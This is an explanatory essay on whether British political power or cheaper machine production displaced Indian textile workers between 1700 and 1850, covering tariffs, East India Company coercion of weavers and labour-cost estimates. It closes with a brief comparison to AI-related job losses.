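# Better technology or political power? Indian textiles, AI and the displacement of human labour

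## What it means to say that technology displaced a worker

Technological displacement is the loss of a job, or of part of its pay, after a machine or a new method takes over tasks that people used to do. Economists have studied it since the early nineteenth century, when British factories that had already mechanised cotton spinning began to mechanise weaving. One of the longest disputes about it concerns India, which was a major exporter of cotton cloth in the early eighteenth century. By the middle of the nineteenth, according to *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson 2005), India had lost all of its export market and much of its home market. Over the same period, British producers acquired machines that spun and wove far faster than people could by hand, and Britain came to rule India. Historians still disagree about how much of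 the loss was due to the machines and how much to British rule. *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar 2026), published in August 2026, gives new estimates of the jobs involved.

A sentence like "the power loom put the weaver out of work" doesn't distinguish between several possible causes. One is technical superiority, meaning that a producer makes goods of the same quality at a lower full cost, or better goods at the same cost, without help from law, force or subsidy. A mill that undersells hand weavers only because the government taxes their cloth but not the mill's is not technically superior.

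Another is political coercion, the use of state or quasi-state power (tariffs, bans, forced contracts, mandates) to make buyers or workers accept an outcome they would otherwise refuse. The definition includes quasi-state power because the English East India Company ("the Company") was a trading monopoly that also ruled growing parts of India from the mid-eighteenth century until 1858.

The remaining candidate is market structure, meaning the number of buyers and sellers and the power each has over prices, wages and terms. The most important case for workers is monopsony, where a single buyer, such as an employer or trading company, can hold down the price it pays.

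These categories overlap. A school textbook from NCERT, India's national curriculum body, describes how the Company lent weavers money for raw material. Weavers who took the loan had to hand their cloth to the Company's agent and could not sell to any other trader. That looks like monopsony, but the same contract is coercion if the agent can also call on the power of a government. Government purchasing, or procurement, is similarly ambiguous because the state is both a large customer and the lawmaker.

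### The English handloom weavers

The causes acted together on England's own weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how machines took over spinning, which turns raw cotton into yarn, from the 1770s. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, which increased the demand for weavers, and from about 1780 to 1800 handloom weavers working at home prospered. Many former spinners joined them. Then, in the 1810s, factories began to adopt the power loom. Weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Knowable Magazine reports that their weekly cash pay fell from 240 pence to 99.

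The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing much of that view. Automation, meaning machines taking over tasks that workers did, raises average output per worker, but pay depends on what one more worker adds, which may not rise with the average.

The loom was only part of what displaced weavers. Factory owners decided who could use the machines and on what terms, and weavers had few other ways to earn a living. The law kept workers from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force.

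Workers had no more votes in 1790, when weavers were doing well, than in 1815, when they were not, so lacking the vote cannot by itself explain why weavers' pay collapsed. It may well explain why they could do so little to slow the fall. Acemoglu and Johnson do not estimate the size of this effect, and it would be hard to do so.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The side with better machines often has more political power too, sometimes because of the machines. In Britain, the growth of manufacturing first enriched factory owners and then gave them a political voice. Comparing a country that has mills with one that does not therefore usually means comparing countries with unequal power as well.

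Prices are the usual evidence for technical superiority, but power can change prices. Economists who study the cotton trade rely on two measures. Unit labour cost, the labour cost of one unit of product, is the wage divided by output per worker. *Falling behind* (Ideas for India, 2018) puts British wages at five times Indian wages. At that ratio, Britain had lower unit labour costs only if a British worker produced more than five times as much as an Indian worker. The own wage is the wage divided by the price of the product the worker makes. When it rises without a rise in productivity, producers become less competitive, because they must sell more cloth to pay each worker.

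Clingingsmith and Williamson turn the own wage into a simple prediction. In their model, with technology held constant,

change in textile employment = −(change in wage − change in cloth price) ÷ (1 − γ)

where all the changes are in per cent and γ, a number below one, is the percentage by which output grows when labour grows by one per cent. If γ is a half and the own wage rises by 10 per cent, textile employment falls by 20 per cent.

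The formula holds whatever moved the price, so it is poor evidence about causes. Better machines in Lancashire, the centre of the English cotton industry, lower the price of cloth in an Indian port, but so do cheaper shipping and a government's decision not to tax imports. Clingingsmith and Williamson think all three were at work in the first half of the nineteenth century. Cheap imported cloth also improved India's terms of trade, the price of what a country sells divided by the price of what it buys, so by that measure India gained while its weavers lost customers.

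Policy can also lead to the invention of a machine. Parliament had legislated Indian cloth out of the English market by 1722, decades before the major spinning inventions, and the British cotton industry grew up behind that barrier. Something similar happened in California when the United States ended the Bracero programme, under which Mexicans worked on American farms. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) estimates that this excluded almost half a million workers. Around the same time, CapRadio reports, two researchers at a public university invented a mechanical tomato harvester. Only large growers could afford it, and a 1979 lawsuit accused the university of spending public money to put thousands of farm workers out of a job. Comparing only the cost of picking a tomato would make this look like a case of better technology, and would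 leave out the change in immigration policy, the university's role and the advantage large growers had.

Separating the effects of trade and technology requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if one cause had been absent. In *Essays in the Economic History of India*, Nagar (2024) builds a model of the Indian economy and runs it three times: with open trade, as in history; with no foreign trade but modern textile machinery; and with no foreign trade and machinery stuck at its early nineteenth-century level. The difference in employment between the first and second runs measures the effect of trade, and the difference between the second and third measures the effect of the machinery.

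This compares the effects of trade and technology, not those of colonial coercion and superior technology. Closing the ports in the model removes British cloth whether it sold because it was cheap or because the colonial government refused to protect Indian producers. The result of a counterfactual depends on what it removes, and much of the disagreement about India comes from people removing different things.

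### Fewer jobs, a smaller share, lower earnings

"Displaced" is ambiguous as well. Deindustrialization means labour leaving manufacturing, and Clingingsmith and Williamson call it strong if the number of manufacturing workers falls and weak if only their share of all workers falls. Suppose a country grows from 100 workers, 20 of them in manufacturing, to 150 workers, 21 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturing has gained a job, but its share of workers has fallen from 20 to 14 per cent, so the deindustrialization is weak.

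A fall in industry's share of the workforce is easy to confuse with a fall in the number of industrial workers. Clingingsmith and Williamson report that industry's share of the Indian workforce was probably 15 to 18 per cent in 1800 and about 10 per cent in 1900, and they infer that strong deindustrialization took place. By their own definition, a falling share establishes only weak deindustrialization, unless the workforce grew too slowly to keep the number of industrial workers from falling.

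A fall in earnings is also different from a loss of work. Many English weavers kept their looms but lost more than half their pay. In India, Nagar finds, the average earnings of handloom weavers, measured in the rice they could buy, did not decline between 1800 and 1940, while those of hand spinners fell. This is partly good news for the weavers, but those whose cloth competed directly with factory cloth tended to switch to other cloth or give up weaving, and the average leaves out those who gave up.

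A table of employment that counts a spinner and a full-time weaver as one worker each will overstate the labour lost when spinners lose their work. A survey of 1809–1813 in Gangetic Bihar, in eastern India, put a spinner's earnings at about 3.25 rupees a year, compared with about 8 rupees for a male day labourer who worked 200 days. Losing a spinner's income could still be a disaster for a widow who lived on it.

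### From cotton boll to cloth

Before cotton could be spun, someone had to gin it (remove the seeds) and card it (loosen and straighten the fibres). People in Ponduru, in south-eastern India, still do this by hand, and Google Arts & Culture's *Ponduru* shows the catfish-bone comb they use.

The usual Indian tool for spinning was the charkha, a wheel that drove a single spindle. The spinner drew the left hand back to stretch the cotton into thread, then returned it to wind the thread onto the spindle. Nagar quotes a textile expert to the Madras government in the 1920s, who estimated eight such strokes a minute for yarn of medium coarseness. Preparing the cotton took about as long as spinning it.

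By Nagar's average, a woman spinning full time would produce about 37 pounds of yarn in a 250-day year. At eight hours a day, 100 pounds would take about 5,400 hours. Other published figures are far higher, with Ideas for India giving 10,000 hours and Acemoglu and Johnson more than 50,000. Differences in fineness probably explain part of the gap. Nagar's data imply fewer than 3,000 hours per 100 pounds for the coarsest yarn and more than 30,000 for a fine one, so any claim about how much more productive machines were than hand spinners depends on the type of yarn.

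In the Bihar survey, almost all the spinners were women, who spun at home in the afternoons. It took three or four full-time spinners to supply one loom.

Weaving crosses two sets of yarn. The warp runs the length of the cloth, and weavers had to stretch and starch it before fixing it to the loom. A shuttle carries the weft from side to side. On older handlooms the weaver threw the shuttle by hand, while the fly shuttle, which Indian weavers adopted widely only after 1900, crosses the loom mechanically. In 1942 an official Indian committee estimated daily output at four square yards for the older loom and seven for the newer one. The finest muslins of Dacca, in eastern Bengal, took far longer, and a single piece of 20 square yards could take a year.

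Unlike spinning, weaving was a full-time trade across most of India. The weaver was usually the male head of the household, as The Wire's *The Invisible Women of Colonial India's Textile Industry* describes, and women and children did much of the preparation.

Spinning was mechanised before weaving. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut the labour needed for 100 pounds of yarn to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Mill yarn was also more even than hand-spun yarn and broke less often. The power loom came later and was fast on plain cloth, but coloured and patterned cloth required frequent changes of weft, which slowed it down, so hand weavers could turn to making those cloths. Mill yarn took income from hand spinners but lowered weavers' costs, because yarn is their raw material.

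### A chronology, 1700–1947

- 1701–1722: Parliament in London legislates Indian cotton cloth out of the English market.
- 1757: The Company conquers Bengal. It had been paying for Indian textiles in bullion and now starts paying out of Bengal's land revenue.
- 1780: Crompton's mule comes into use in Britain.
- 1824: Machine-spun yarn first reaches Dacca, by the account of a British official who lived there.
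- About 1830: British cloth begins to compete with Indian cloth inside India.
- 1854: Cowasji Nanabhai Davar founds a cotton mill in Bombay, and This Day's *Spinning the Thread of Country's Fate* dates its first production to 1856.
- 1858: Political control of India passes from the Company to the British Crown.
- 1861–1865: The American Civil War cuts off American cotton, and foreign mills turn to India's.
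- 1905: The Swadeshi movement begins, which Hai (2024), in *Adjusting to Obsolescence*, describes as a mass protest against both colonial administration and free trade.
- 1925: The government of India decides to abolish its excise duty on cotton goods. The Auckland Star's *Indian Cotton Duty* (1925) carries a complaint from Lancashire's members of Parliament.
- 1947: India becomes independent.

### The link to AI

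When a company cuts staff after buying AI software, the same explanations are possible. The software may do the work better or more cheaply, the workers may have nowhere else to go, or government policy may have favoured one side. The company may also be AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts it made for other reasons. Acemoglu and Johnson draw their lessons for AI from the English weavers. The Bloomberg columnist Andy Mukherjee brought the comparison to India in 2024, when the country's outsourcing industry was shrinking for the first time in more than 25 years, and asked whether AI might explain part of the decline. The older Indian case is useful because both machinery and political power played a part, and both changed over time, under the East India Company, then the Crown, then the tariffs of the interwar years. It also allows a comparison between two neighbouring trades, since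 hand spinning nearly disappeared while handloom weaving survived. Its records cover the better part of two centuries, whereas those on AI and jobs cover only a few years.

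## The case that British power destroyed Indian textiles

The best-known account blames India's losses mainly on British power. It holds that Indian weavers could have beaten British ones in a fair contest, but Britain used its control of laws, taxes and trade to prevent one. Indian nationalists built much of their case against colonial rule on this argument, but one of its most quoted statements came from an Englishman, Horace Hayman Wilson, a Sanskrit scholar who had worked for the Company in Calcutta. In the 1840s he published an extended edition of James Mill's *History of British India*. Writing about 1813, he reported testimony that Indian cottons and silks could sell in Britain at a profit for 50 to 60 per cent less than British ones, and wrote that Britain kept them out with bans or with duties of 70 and 80 per cent. Wilson thought the mills of Paisley and Manchester would never have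 got started without these measures, and that the British manufacturer had used "the arm of political injustice" to strangle a competitor.

Karl Marx wrote in the *New-York Daily Tribune* in June 1853 that England first drove Indian cottons out of Europe, then sent yarn to India, and finally flooded India with cloth. He blamed the "British intruder" for breaking up the handloom and the spinning wheel, and people often cite the article as evidence for coercion. But in the same article he attributes the collapse of India's village economy less to the British tax-gatherer and soldier than to "English steam and English free trade". Steam is a technology, while free trade was a policy in which Indians had no say.

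Dadabhai Naoroji, a businessman and later one of the first Indians to sit in the House of Commons, was more interested in tax. In 1867 he argued that nearly a quarter of the revenue raised in India left the country for Britain, and he developed this into the theory of the "drain" in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901). Romesh Chunder Dutt, a former Indian Civil Service official, made the fullest case about textiles in a two-volume economic history published in 1902 and 1904. Dutt argued that British policy weakened Indian manufactures, the power loom completed their decline, and when Indians set up power looms of their own, Britain taxed them. Jawaharlal Nehru, who became independent India's first prime minister, argued in *The Discovery of India* (1946) that the parts of India that had been under British rule the longest were the poorest.

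In *Capital* (1867), Marx quoted the Governor-General of India as having reported in 1834–35 that "the bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India". The sentence is the most famous in this literature, and Nehru repeated it, but nobody has traced it to any report by a Governor-General. It is therefore poor evidence that weavers were destitute in those years, though many may have been.

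### Keeping Indian cloth out of Britain

Parliament passed the first Calico Act in 1701, under pressure from wool and silk makers. It banned the sale in Britain of printed calico, a plain-woven cotton, but still allowed imports of white calico for British printers to print. The Act of 1721 removed this exception. Under both Acts, the East India Company could still import Indian cloth for re-export. Broadberry and Gupta report in *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* that these measures remained in force, with amendments, until 1774.

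The Company's purchases suggest that the Acts did not ruin Indian weavers. Purchases fell from about 598,000 pieces a year in 1700–04 to 204,000 in 1705–09, according to the economic historian Bishnupriya Gupta's chapter in Riello and Roy's *How India Clothed the World* (2009), but war and a shortage of silver contributed to that drop. By 1725–29, with the stricter Act in force, the Company was shipping 821,000 pieces a year, the most since the early 1680s.

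Some of this cloth reached British customers illegally. Much of the rest went to Africa, where slave traders used it to buy captives. *Cotton Textile Exports from the Indian Subcontinent, 1680-1780* (Parthasarathi 2005) reports that British merchants sold about £102,000 of Indian cloth in West Africa in 1709–18 and £776,000 in 1729–38. Parthasarathi thinks the two largest export markets in the eighteenth century were probably West Africa and the region from North Africa to West Asia. Parliament had closed neither of them. Indian weavers lost a rich market because of the Calico Acts, but they found others.

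Britain's import duties in the early nineteenth century are a better candidate. Dutt reprinted the rates from parliamentary evidence. In 1812 Britain charged duties of 71⅔ per cent on the value of Indian calicoes and 27⅓ per cent on that of muslins (finer, more loosely woven cottons). In 1824 the rates were 67½ and 37½ per cent. By 1832 both had fallen to 10 per cent.

The timing of the duties supports Wilson's case in one respect. Broadberry and Gupta find that high wages and expensive raw cotton held British producers back until after the Napoleonic Wars, and that Indian producers did not face the full force of British competition until the 1830s. So Britain's duties were heaviest when some Indian cloth could still compete, and Britain lowered them once Indian cloth was little threat to its own producers.

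Wilson's claim about the mills fares worse. After 1774, imports of cotton cloth exceeded re-exports by a wide margin until the beginning of the nineteenth century, so a good deal of Indian cloth must have been staying in Britain. British output nevertheless grew by 10.8 per cent a year between 1780 and 1800. British mills took off while Indian cloth was on sale in their home market. (Whether the earlier Acts helped the industry to get started is a separate dispute.)

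Trade figures by destination offer evidence for both sides. Gupta reproduces estimates by the economic historian Michael Twomey, in which India sent Britain about 2.2 million pieces a year in the 1790s and only 271,000 in the 1830s. Total Indian exports fell much less, from 4.5 million to 3 million. These figures imply that exports to the rest of the world rose slightly, from about 2.3 million pieces to 2.7 million. The whole decline was in trade with Britain, as someone who blamed British duties would expect.

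But merchants shipped some of the cloth sent to Britain on to Africa and the Americas, where British home duties made no difference, and India lost those markets too. Clingingsmith and Williamson point out that Parliament left the Atlantic trade open to competition, yet the Indian share of textiles in the West African trade fell from about 38 per cent in the 1730s to 22 per cent in the 1780s and 3 per cent in the 1840s. The cut to 10 per cent didn't bring the British market back either. Exports to Britain averaged 304,000 pieces a year in the 1840s, barely more than in the decade before. The duties probably hastened the loss of the British market, but they can't explain why India failed to recover it.

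### Letting British cloth into India

In the 1820s British cotton cloth entered Bengal at a duty of 2½ per cent. Nationalist writers often contrasted this with the higher duties on Indian cloth in London, and Bengali petitioners complained of the unequal treatment as early as 1831.

The Company's taxes inside India get less attention and may have mattered more. In a letter of 1835, Lord Ellenborough, the minister then in charge of Indian affairs, added up the duties on Indian cloth sold within India. They were 5 per cent on the raw cotton, 7½ per cent on the yarn, 2½ per cent on the cloth and another 2½ per cent if it was dyed after receiving its pass as white cloth. With all four duties, the total was 17½ per cent, seven times the rate on British cloth. Cloth that did not travel far escaped most of this, so the burden was heaviest on weavers who supplied distant towns. Until Bengal abolished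 its inland duties in 1836, the government there taxed the local product more heavily than the import, which is as clear an example of political coercion as any in this history.

Later policy responded to the government's need for money and to complaints from Lancashire. Short of funds after the rebellion of 1857, the government of India raised the duty on imported cotton cloth to 10 per cent in 1859. British manufacturers protested, and by 1862 the rate was back to 5 per cent. In 1882 the government abolished the duty. When a budget crisis forced it to tax imported cotton again in 1894, it also imposed a matching excise, a tax on domestic production, on Indian mills. From 1896 imported cloth and Indian mill cloth each paid 3½ per cent. The excise lasted until 1925.

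The excise is good evidence of whose interests the government put first. But it cannot have destroyed hand weaving, because it fell on the Indian mills that competed with handloom weavers, not on the weavers. If it affected handlooms at all, it helped them slightly. Nationalist accounts tend to combine the tax on mills and the decline of the handloom into one story of British injustice, though they harmed different people.

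From 1849 the government guaranteed British railway companies a return of 5 per cent on their capital, and Indian taxpayers made up any shortfall. The main lines ran inland from the ports, which nationalists took as proof that they were built to carry British goods in and raw materials out. Roy (2011) lends this some support in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, writing that regional histories show hand spinning did not begin to decline until the railways reached further inland from the 1870s. If so, public money helped machine-made yarn reach the places where it put spinners out of work. But the guarantee does not explain why the yarn was cheap when it left the factory, and the same railways could carry it to handloom weavers who wanted to buy it.

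### How the Company bought cloth

Tariffs affected Indian weavers indirectly, but the Company dealt with many of them directly. It bought cloth as merchants in Bengal had long done, by paying weavers part of the price in advance. Weavers used the cash to buy yarn and feed their families until the cloth was ready. The merchant had first claim on the cloth, and debt could give the merchant real power over the weaver. Competition among buyers limited that power. Om Prakash, in another chapter of Riello and Roy, quotes Dutch officials who wrote from the port of Hughli in 1700 that there were now so many buyers that weavers "can no longer be coerced".

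That changed after the Company won the battle of Plassey in 1757 and, in 1765, gained the right to collect Bengal's land revenue. Prakash's main source is a 1767 report by Johannes Mathias Ross, a merchant of the Dutch East India Company, who toured the weaving districts with English and French representatives. Ross heard that about 400 weavers in one village had to work only for the English. When some of them wove for the French, the English Company's men cut the cloth off the looms and punished the weavers. In the district of Haripal, the Company forced contracts worth 155,000 rupees on the best weavers, making each accept an advance on as much cloth as the weaver could hope to produce in a year. In May it ordered the district's weavers to work for nobody else for the next three months. When six weavers protested about low prices, the English representative, John Bitter, had them arrested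 and sent to Calcutta.

At Khirpai, Bitter detained the 41 intermediary merchants who supplied the Company and told each of them how much cloth to deliver. Those who refused received ten strokes of the cane and went to jail until they signed. Their quotas totalled 31,429 pieces, from an area that could produce perhaps 50,000 a year for all its buyers. The Company paid about 12 rupees for a piece that would have fetched 16 from the Dutch.

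Even the agreed price was a maximum. The Company sorted cloth into five grades and took off 6¼ per cent of the top price for each step down, so a wide muslin contracted at 24 rupees earned only 18 in the lowest grade. It sorted each piece five times between delivery and Calcutta. The Dutch would have accepted as first quality cloth that the English graded third. Officials could also use the system to enrich themselves. In 1767 Bitter rejected 896 pieces, many of which the merchants then sold on the open market for 6½ to 7 rupees more than the Company's valuation. Bitter kept 3 rupees a piece and the Company's chief Indian agent kept half a rupee.

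The weavers said they were losing one or two rupees on each piece from the yarn alone. They sent a delegation to Calcutta and came back with an order for better prices, which Bitter ignored. Within eight days in July, 26 weavers fled.

Ross worked for a rival that was losing its supply of cloth, so he had strong reason to exaggerate English abuses. But William Bolts, a hostile former employee of the English Company, gave a similar account. Bolts had traded on the side while working for the Company, which expelled him from Bengal in 1768. In *Considerations on India Affairs* (1772), he wrote that agents made weavers sign contracts without much regard to their consent, and set prices 15 to 40 per cent below what the cloth would fetch in the open market. Ross's gap of 25 per cent lies inside that range. Bolts is also the source of the popular story that the Company cut off weavers' thumbs, but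 he wrote that some silk winders had cut off their own thumbs so that nobody could force them to wind silk.

Indians did much of the enforcing. According to Ross, one of the Company's Indian agents whipped an intermediary merchant to death, and the merchants treated weavers badly. A textbook author in the Historical Association's *Empire 2 Transcript* objects to the nationalist narrative partly because it assumes all Indians were victims. The objection is fair, though the agents at Khirpai got their power from the Company.

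*Contracts, hold-up, and exports* (Kranton and Swamy, 2008) helps explain why force was used when advances had worked for so long. It models the problem with an exporter, its agents and a producer. The producer can take the advance and then sell the goods to someone else. Once the goods are made, the agent can pay less than promised. If weavers are free to sell to anyone, the exporter may lose its advances, but if they can sell only to the exporter, its agents can underpay them. Weavers who expect this will want to avoid the contract.

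At Khirpai, a weaver who had promised the Company a piece of cloth at 12 rupees could gain 4 rupees by selling it to the Dutch instead. The Company stopped this by punishing such sales. Once weavers could no longer sell to the Dutch, the Company's agents could mark the cloth down.

### Was the Company really the only buyer?

Gupta, in the Riello and Roy collection, doubts that the Company had the market power this story implies. The Company's own purchases made up only 13 per cent of recorded sales from the Dhaka weaving centres in 1786. Private traders bought most of the rest, and many of them were Company employees trading for themselves. One estimate is that the Company controlled a third of output. Through the 1770s its officials kept complaining that they could not get enough cloth, which suggests that weavers had other buyers. In 1776 the Company's chief at Luckipore wrote that it was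 paying less than the cloth cost to make, and that weavers covered the loss by selling secretly to private traders.

According to Gupta, the price of cloth in Europe squeezed the weavers. The Company had to sell for whatever buyers in London would pay, and from the middle of the eighteenth century that price stopped rising while costs in India continued to rise. The price of a maund (a unit of weight) of raw cotton in Dhaka rose from 2 rupees in 1738 to 24 in 1762. Gupta also cites figures from Hameeda Hossain's *The Company Weavers of Bengal* (1988) showing that in 1790 weavers wanted 12, 25 and 40 per cent more than the Company offered for three grades of muslin.

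This shows that there were other buyers, but it doesn't rule out coercion. Gupta finds that a rise in costs would leave the Company short of cloth whether it was a single powerful buyer or one of many competing buyers, so we can't use the shortages to determine which kind of market it was. The price gap is better evidence. In an ordinary competitive market, a buyer that offers 12 rupees when another offers 16 gets no cloth, unless it also offers something else of value.

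Gupta suggests that it did, because the Company's advances carried no interest while borrowers in towns paid 12 to 15 per cent a year. But even if the Company had advanced the whole 12 rupees for a full year, the interest saved at 15 per cent would have been 1.8 rupees, less than half of the gap. Force, or the fear of it, is the most likely explanation for the rest.

Western India is a useful comparison because the Company gained power there later. Lakshmi Subramanian, in the same collection, describes how the Company had only partial authority in Surat until it annexed the city in 1800. Until then, weavers and small dealers carried on a large secret trade with the Portuguese, which the Company's own contractors valued at 2.5 to 4 million rupees a year. To get cloth past the Company's guards, groups of men fastened it around their legs and went through the streets singing and dancing. After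 the annexation, weavers who defaulted on contracts faced prosecution, and inspectors went from house to house recording when each weaver started and finished a piece. The trade and most of the buyers stayed the same, but weavers lost much of their bargaining power when the Company became the government.

The effect on the amount of cloth produced is less clear. Ross counted 3,223 usable looms in two districts but only 5,582 weavers and assistants, far fewer than the nearly 13,000 needed at four people to a loom. Ross attributed the shortage partly to the Company's buying methods, which had driven weavers into farming, and partly to recent disturbances and the Company's recruitment of soldiers and labourers. Prakash nevertheless concludes that Bengal's output held up over the longer run, while weavers and merchants received a substantially smaller share of its value. So the best-documented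 coercion lowered weavers' earnings decades before machine-made cloth arrived in quantity, but it did not put most of them out of work.

### Paying for cloth with Indian taxes

Once the Company began paying for Bengal's cloth with Bengal's own taxes instead of silver, India received nothing in return for the cloth sent to London. These purchases, which the Company called its "investment", were the original form of the drain of wealth from India to Britain. Edmund Burke attacked them in a parliamentary report of 1783.

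Tax money taken from the countryside, though, returned to the weaving villages as advances for cloth, at poor prices. A table of historical estimates in Macmillan's *Cotton Textile Production and Consumption in India* shows exports to Britain rising from 632,000 pieces a year in 1750–54 to about 1,355,000 in 1800–04. Anyone who dates the ruin of Bengal's weavers to the conquest has to explain why, half a century after Plassey, Britain was buying twice as much Indian cloth as before.

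The transfer also reduced demand for cloth elsewhere. Peasants who paid more tax had less to spend, and the Indian courts that had bought the finest textiles lost their revenues. Roy notes that the usual account dates the fall in aristocratic demand from about 1765, the year the Company took over Bengal's revenue. Nobody has reliable figures for both the Company's purchases and the lost Indian demand, so it is hard to say whether the drain raised or lowered total spending on Indian cloth in these decades. The benefit to weavers was temporary, because the Company bought cloth only as long as it could sell it in Europe. By the time Naoroji was writing, India was paying Britain largely with farm products such as raw cotton and opium, which brought weavers no orders.

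### How much of the industry depended on exports

If British policy did most of its damage by closing foreign markets, the size of the damage depends on how much cloth India exported. Historians often put peak exports at about 50 million yards a year. The Macmillan table puts home use at 1,741 million yards in 1801, which would make exports about 3 per cent of output. Roy has put the share at perhaps 1 per cent, and Gupta cites an estimate of 10 per cent. On any of these figures, India could have lost all its exports and kept at least nine-tenths of its weaving.

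Parthasarathi traced the figure of 50 million yards to the opening page of a 1957 book on the British cotton industry by R. Robson, and found it unconvincing. Robson added about 30 million yards of exports to the United Kingdom in the 1790s to about 20 million sent elsewhere. The calculation leaves out everything that Asian merchants exported. It also uses a decade when, in Parthasarathi's view, exports were already falling, partly because the Company had shut other buyers out of Bengal and South India.

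Parthasarathi's other objection matters more for judging the nationalist case. Export weaving was concentrated in a few regions, chiefly Gujarat, Bengal and the south-east, so an average for the whole subcontinent hides what happened there. Parthasarathi estimates that the Dutch and English companies alone bought about 22 per cent of the cloth made in south-eastern India in the 1720s. This figure relies on an early nineteenth-century estimate of the region's cotton use. If the region used twice as much, the share falls to 11 per cent. Prakash calculates that the two companies provided perhaps a tenth of textile employment in Bengal around 1700, though he calls the calculation extremely crude. In the Godavari delta, on the south-eastern coast, the companies bought around half of the cloth produced in the late seventeenth century.

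These regional figures make the nationalist account much more believable for places like the Godavari delta, or for Dacca with its fine muslins, than for India as a whole. A village that wove for export could lose most of its income within a generation while total Indian output hardly moved. But the great majority of weavers sold to other Indians, and British import duties could not take those customers away. Their trouble began after about 1820, when British cloth arrived in Indian markets in large quantities. Colonial policy let it in almost untaxed, but a low tariff could ruin Indian weavers only if the cloth was already cheap.

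## The case that cheaper machine production displaced Indian textile workers

British cloth was cheap in India after 1820 because British producers had found ways of making it with very little labour. On this view, the machines would have outcompeted Indian hand workers whoever governed India. The most careful version of the case is Broadberry and Gupta's journal article *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700-1850* (2009), first circulated as a working paper in 2005. They set out to explain how Britain, where wages were much higher than in India, came to sell cotton cloth for less.

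### Wages and output per worker

Around 1680 a craftsman in Lancashire earned about 6 shillings a week, and a weaver in south-eastern India earned about 1.5 shillings. By about 1770 a Lancashire handloom weaver earned 9 shillings and the Indian wage was unchanged, so the Lancashire wage had risen from four times the Indian wage to six times.

These are silver wages, meaning money wages converted by the silver content of the two currencies. Food was much cheaper in India, so Indian weavers were not six times poorer than English ones. But exporters sold cloth at a world price in silver, so the silver wage mattered to British manufacturers competing with India.

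To see what the wage gap did to costs, Broadberry and Gupta divide it by the gap in output per worker. With India at 100 throughout,

British unit labour cost = (British wage ÷ British output per worker) × 100

For 1770 the British wage figure is 600, with India set at 100. Direct measures of output per worker are scarce, so Broadberry and Gupta estimate it from the number of people at each loom. Two or three men worked a loom full time in India, compared with one weaver in Lancashire. If the looms made equal amounts of cloth, a British weaver produced two to three times as much as an Indian one, and Broadberry and Gupta use the midpoint, 250. Dividing 600 by 250 gives a unit labour cost of 240, so the labour in a piece of cloth cost 2.4 times as much in Britain as in India.

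The wage figure for 1820 is 517. Lancashire earnings had risen to 13s 3d by about 1790, in the handloom weavers' good years, but were back to 10s 4d by 1820, against 2s in India. Broadberry and Gupta estimate output per worker from prices. The price of British cotton exports fell by a factor of 4.65 between the early 1770s and the early 1820s, or 6.53 in real terms, since other prices rose. They treat the real fall as the growth in British output per worker and assume that Indian output per worker stayed the same. Multiplying 250 by 6.53 gives roughly 1,625, the figure they use, and dividing 517 by 1,625 gives a unit labour cost of 32.

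In fifty years, then, British labour costs went from more than twice the Indian level to about a third of it.

Broadberry and Gupta also think that the wage gap caused the inventions. At British wages nobody could make a profit using Indian methods, so anyone who wanted to imitate Indian cloth had to find a way to use less labour. In support, they cite a study that classed 42.8 per cent of eighteenth-century innovations in British textiles as "factor saving", meaning that they economised on inputs such as labour. The economic historian Robert Allen has made a related argument about the high wages of British spinners. Humphries and Schneider dispute it in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, pointing out that it requires the cost of hand spinning in Britain to have risen before the inventions, and that the surviving records of spinners' pay are fragmentary. The unit labour cost calculation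 doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns only what the machines did to costs.

### How fast the machines spun

Most of the early gains were in spinning, and their size depended on how fine the yarn was. Spinners measure fineness by the "count", the number of 840-yard lengths (hanks) in a pound, so 80s yarn is much finer than 20s.

Broadberry and Gupta report that spinning 100 pounds of 80s yarn took 2,000 hours on Crompton's mule and 300 on mules with power assistance. A 100-spindle mule took 1,000 hours in 1790, and Richard Roberts's automatic mule took 135 in 1825. The corresponding guess for an Indian hand spinner is 50,000 hours. Ideas for India compares the mule's 2,000 hours with 10,000 for hand spinning, but the 10,000 figure is for coarser yarn, so the comparison understates how much labour the first mules saved.

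Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery from 1780 to 1835 and combined the sizes of the machines with contemporary reports of how fast they ran. They think earlier historians exaggerated the importance of the first inventions and neglected the improvements that followed. They estimate that a hand spinner made about eight hanks of coarse yarn a day. A worker made about 26 on a 16-spindle jenny (the first successful multi-spindle machine) in the 1770s, 40 on an early mule, and about 140 on a typical hand-driven mule of the 1790s. By the early 1830s, a worker on a power-assisted mule made over 800.

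British wages were six times as high as Indian wages. If spinners in the two countries worked the wheel at about the same speed, a jenny that tripled output would still have left British yarn more expensive than Indian yarn. The first mules and water-frames (Richard Arkwright's spinning machine) raised output five or six times, which would have roughly closed the gap. Only the bigger machines of the 1790s put British spinners well ahead.

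Prices fell accordingly. Broadberry and Gupta take the figures below from Harley's *Cotton Textile Prices and the Industrial Revolution*. The prices are in 1825–29 money, with yarn in pence per pound and cloth in shillings per piece.

| | 1780–84 | 1800–04 | 1820–24 | Price fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse yarn (18s) | 47 | 27 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Medium yarn (40s) | 168 | 55 | 22 | 7.6 |
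| Very fine yarn (100s) | 761 (1785–89) | 80 | 51 | 14.9 |
| Calico | 52 | 24 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Muslin | 116 | 38 | 40 | 2.9 |

The finer the yarn, the more its price fell. Cloth prices fell less than most yarn prices because weaving had changed little. Inventors had worked on a power loom since the 1770s, but according to Broadberry and Gupta none succeeded commercially until 1822.

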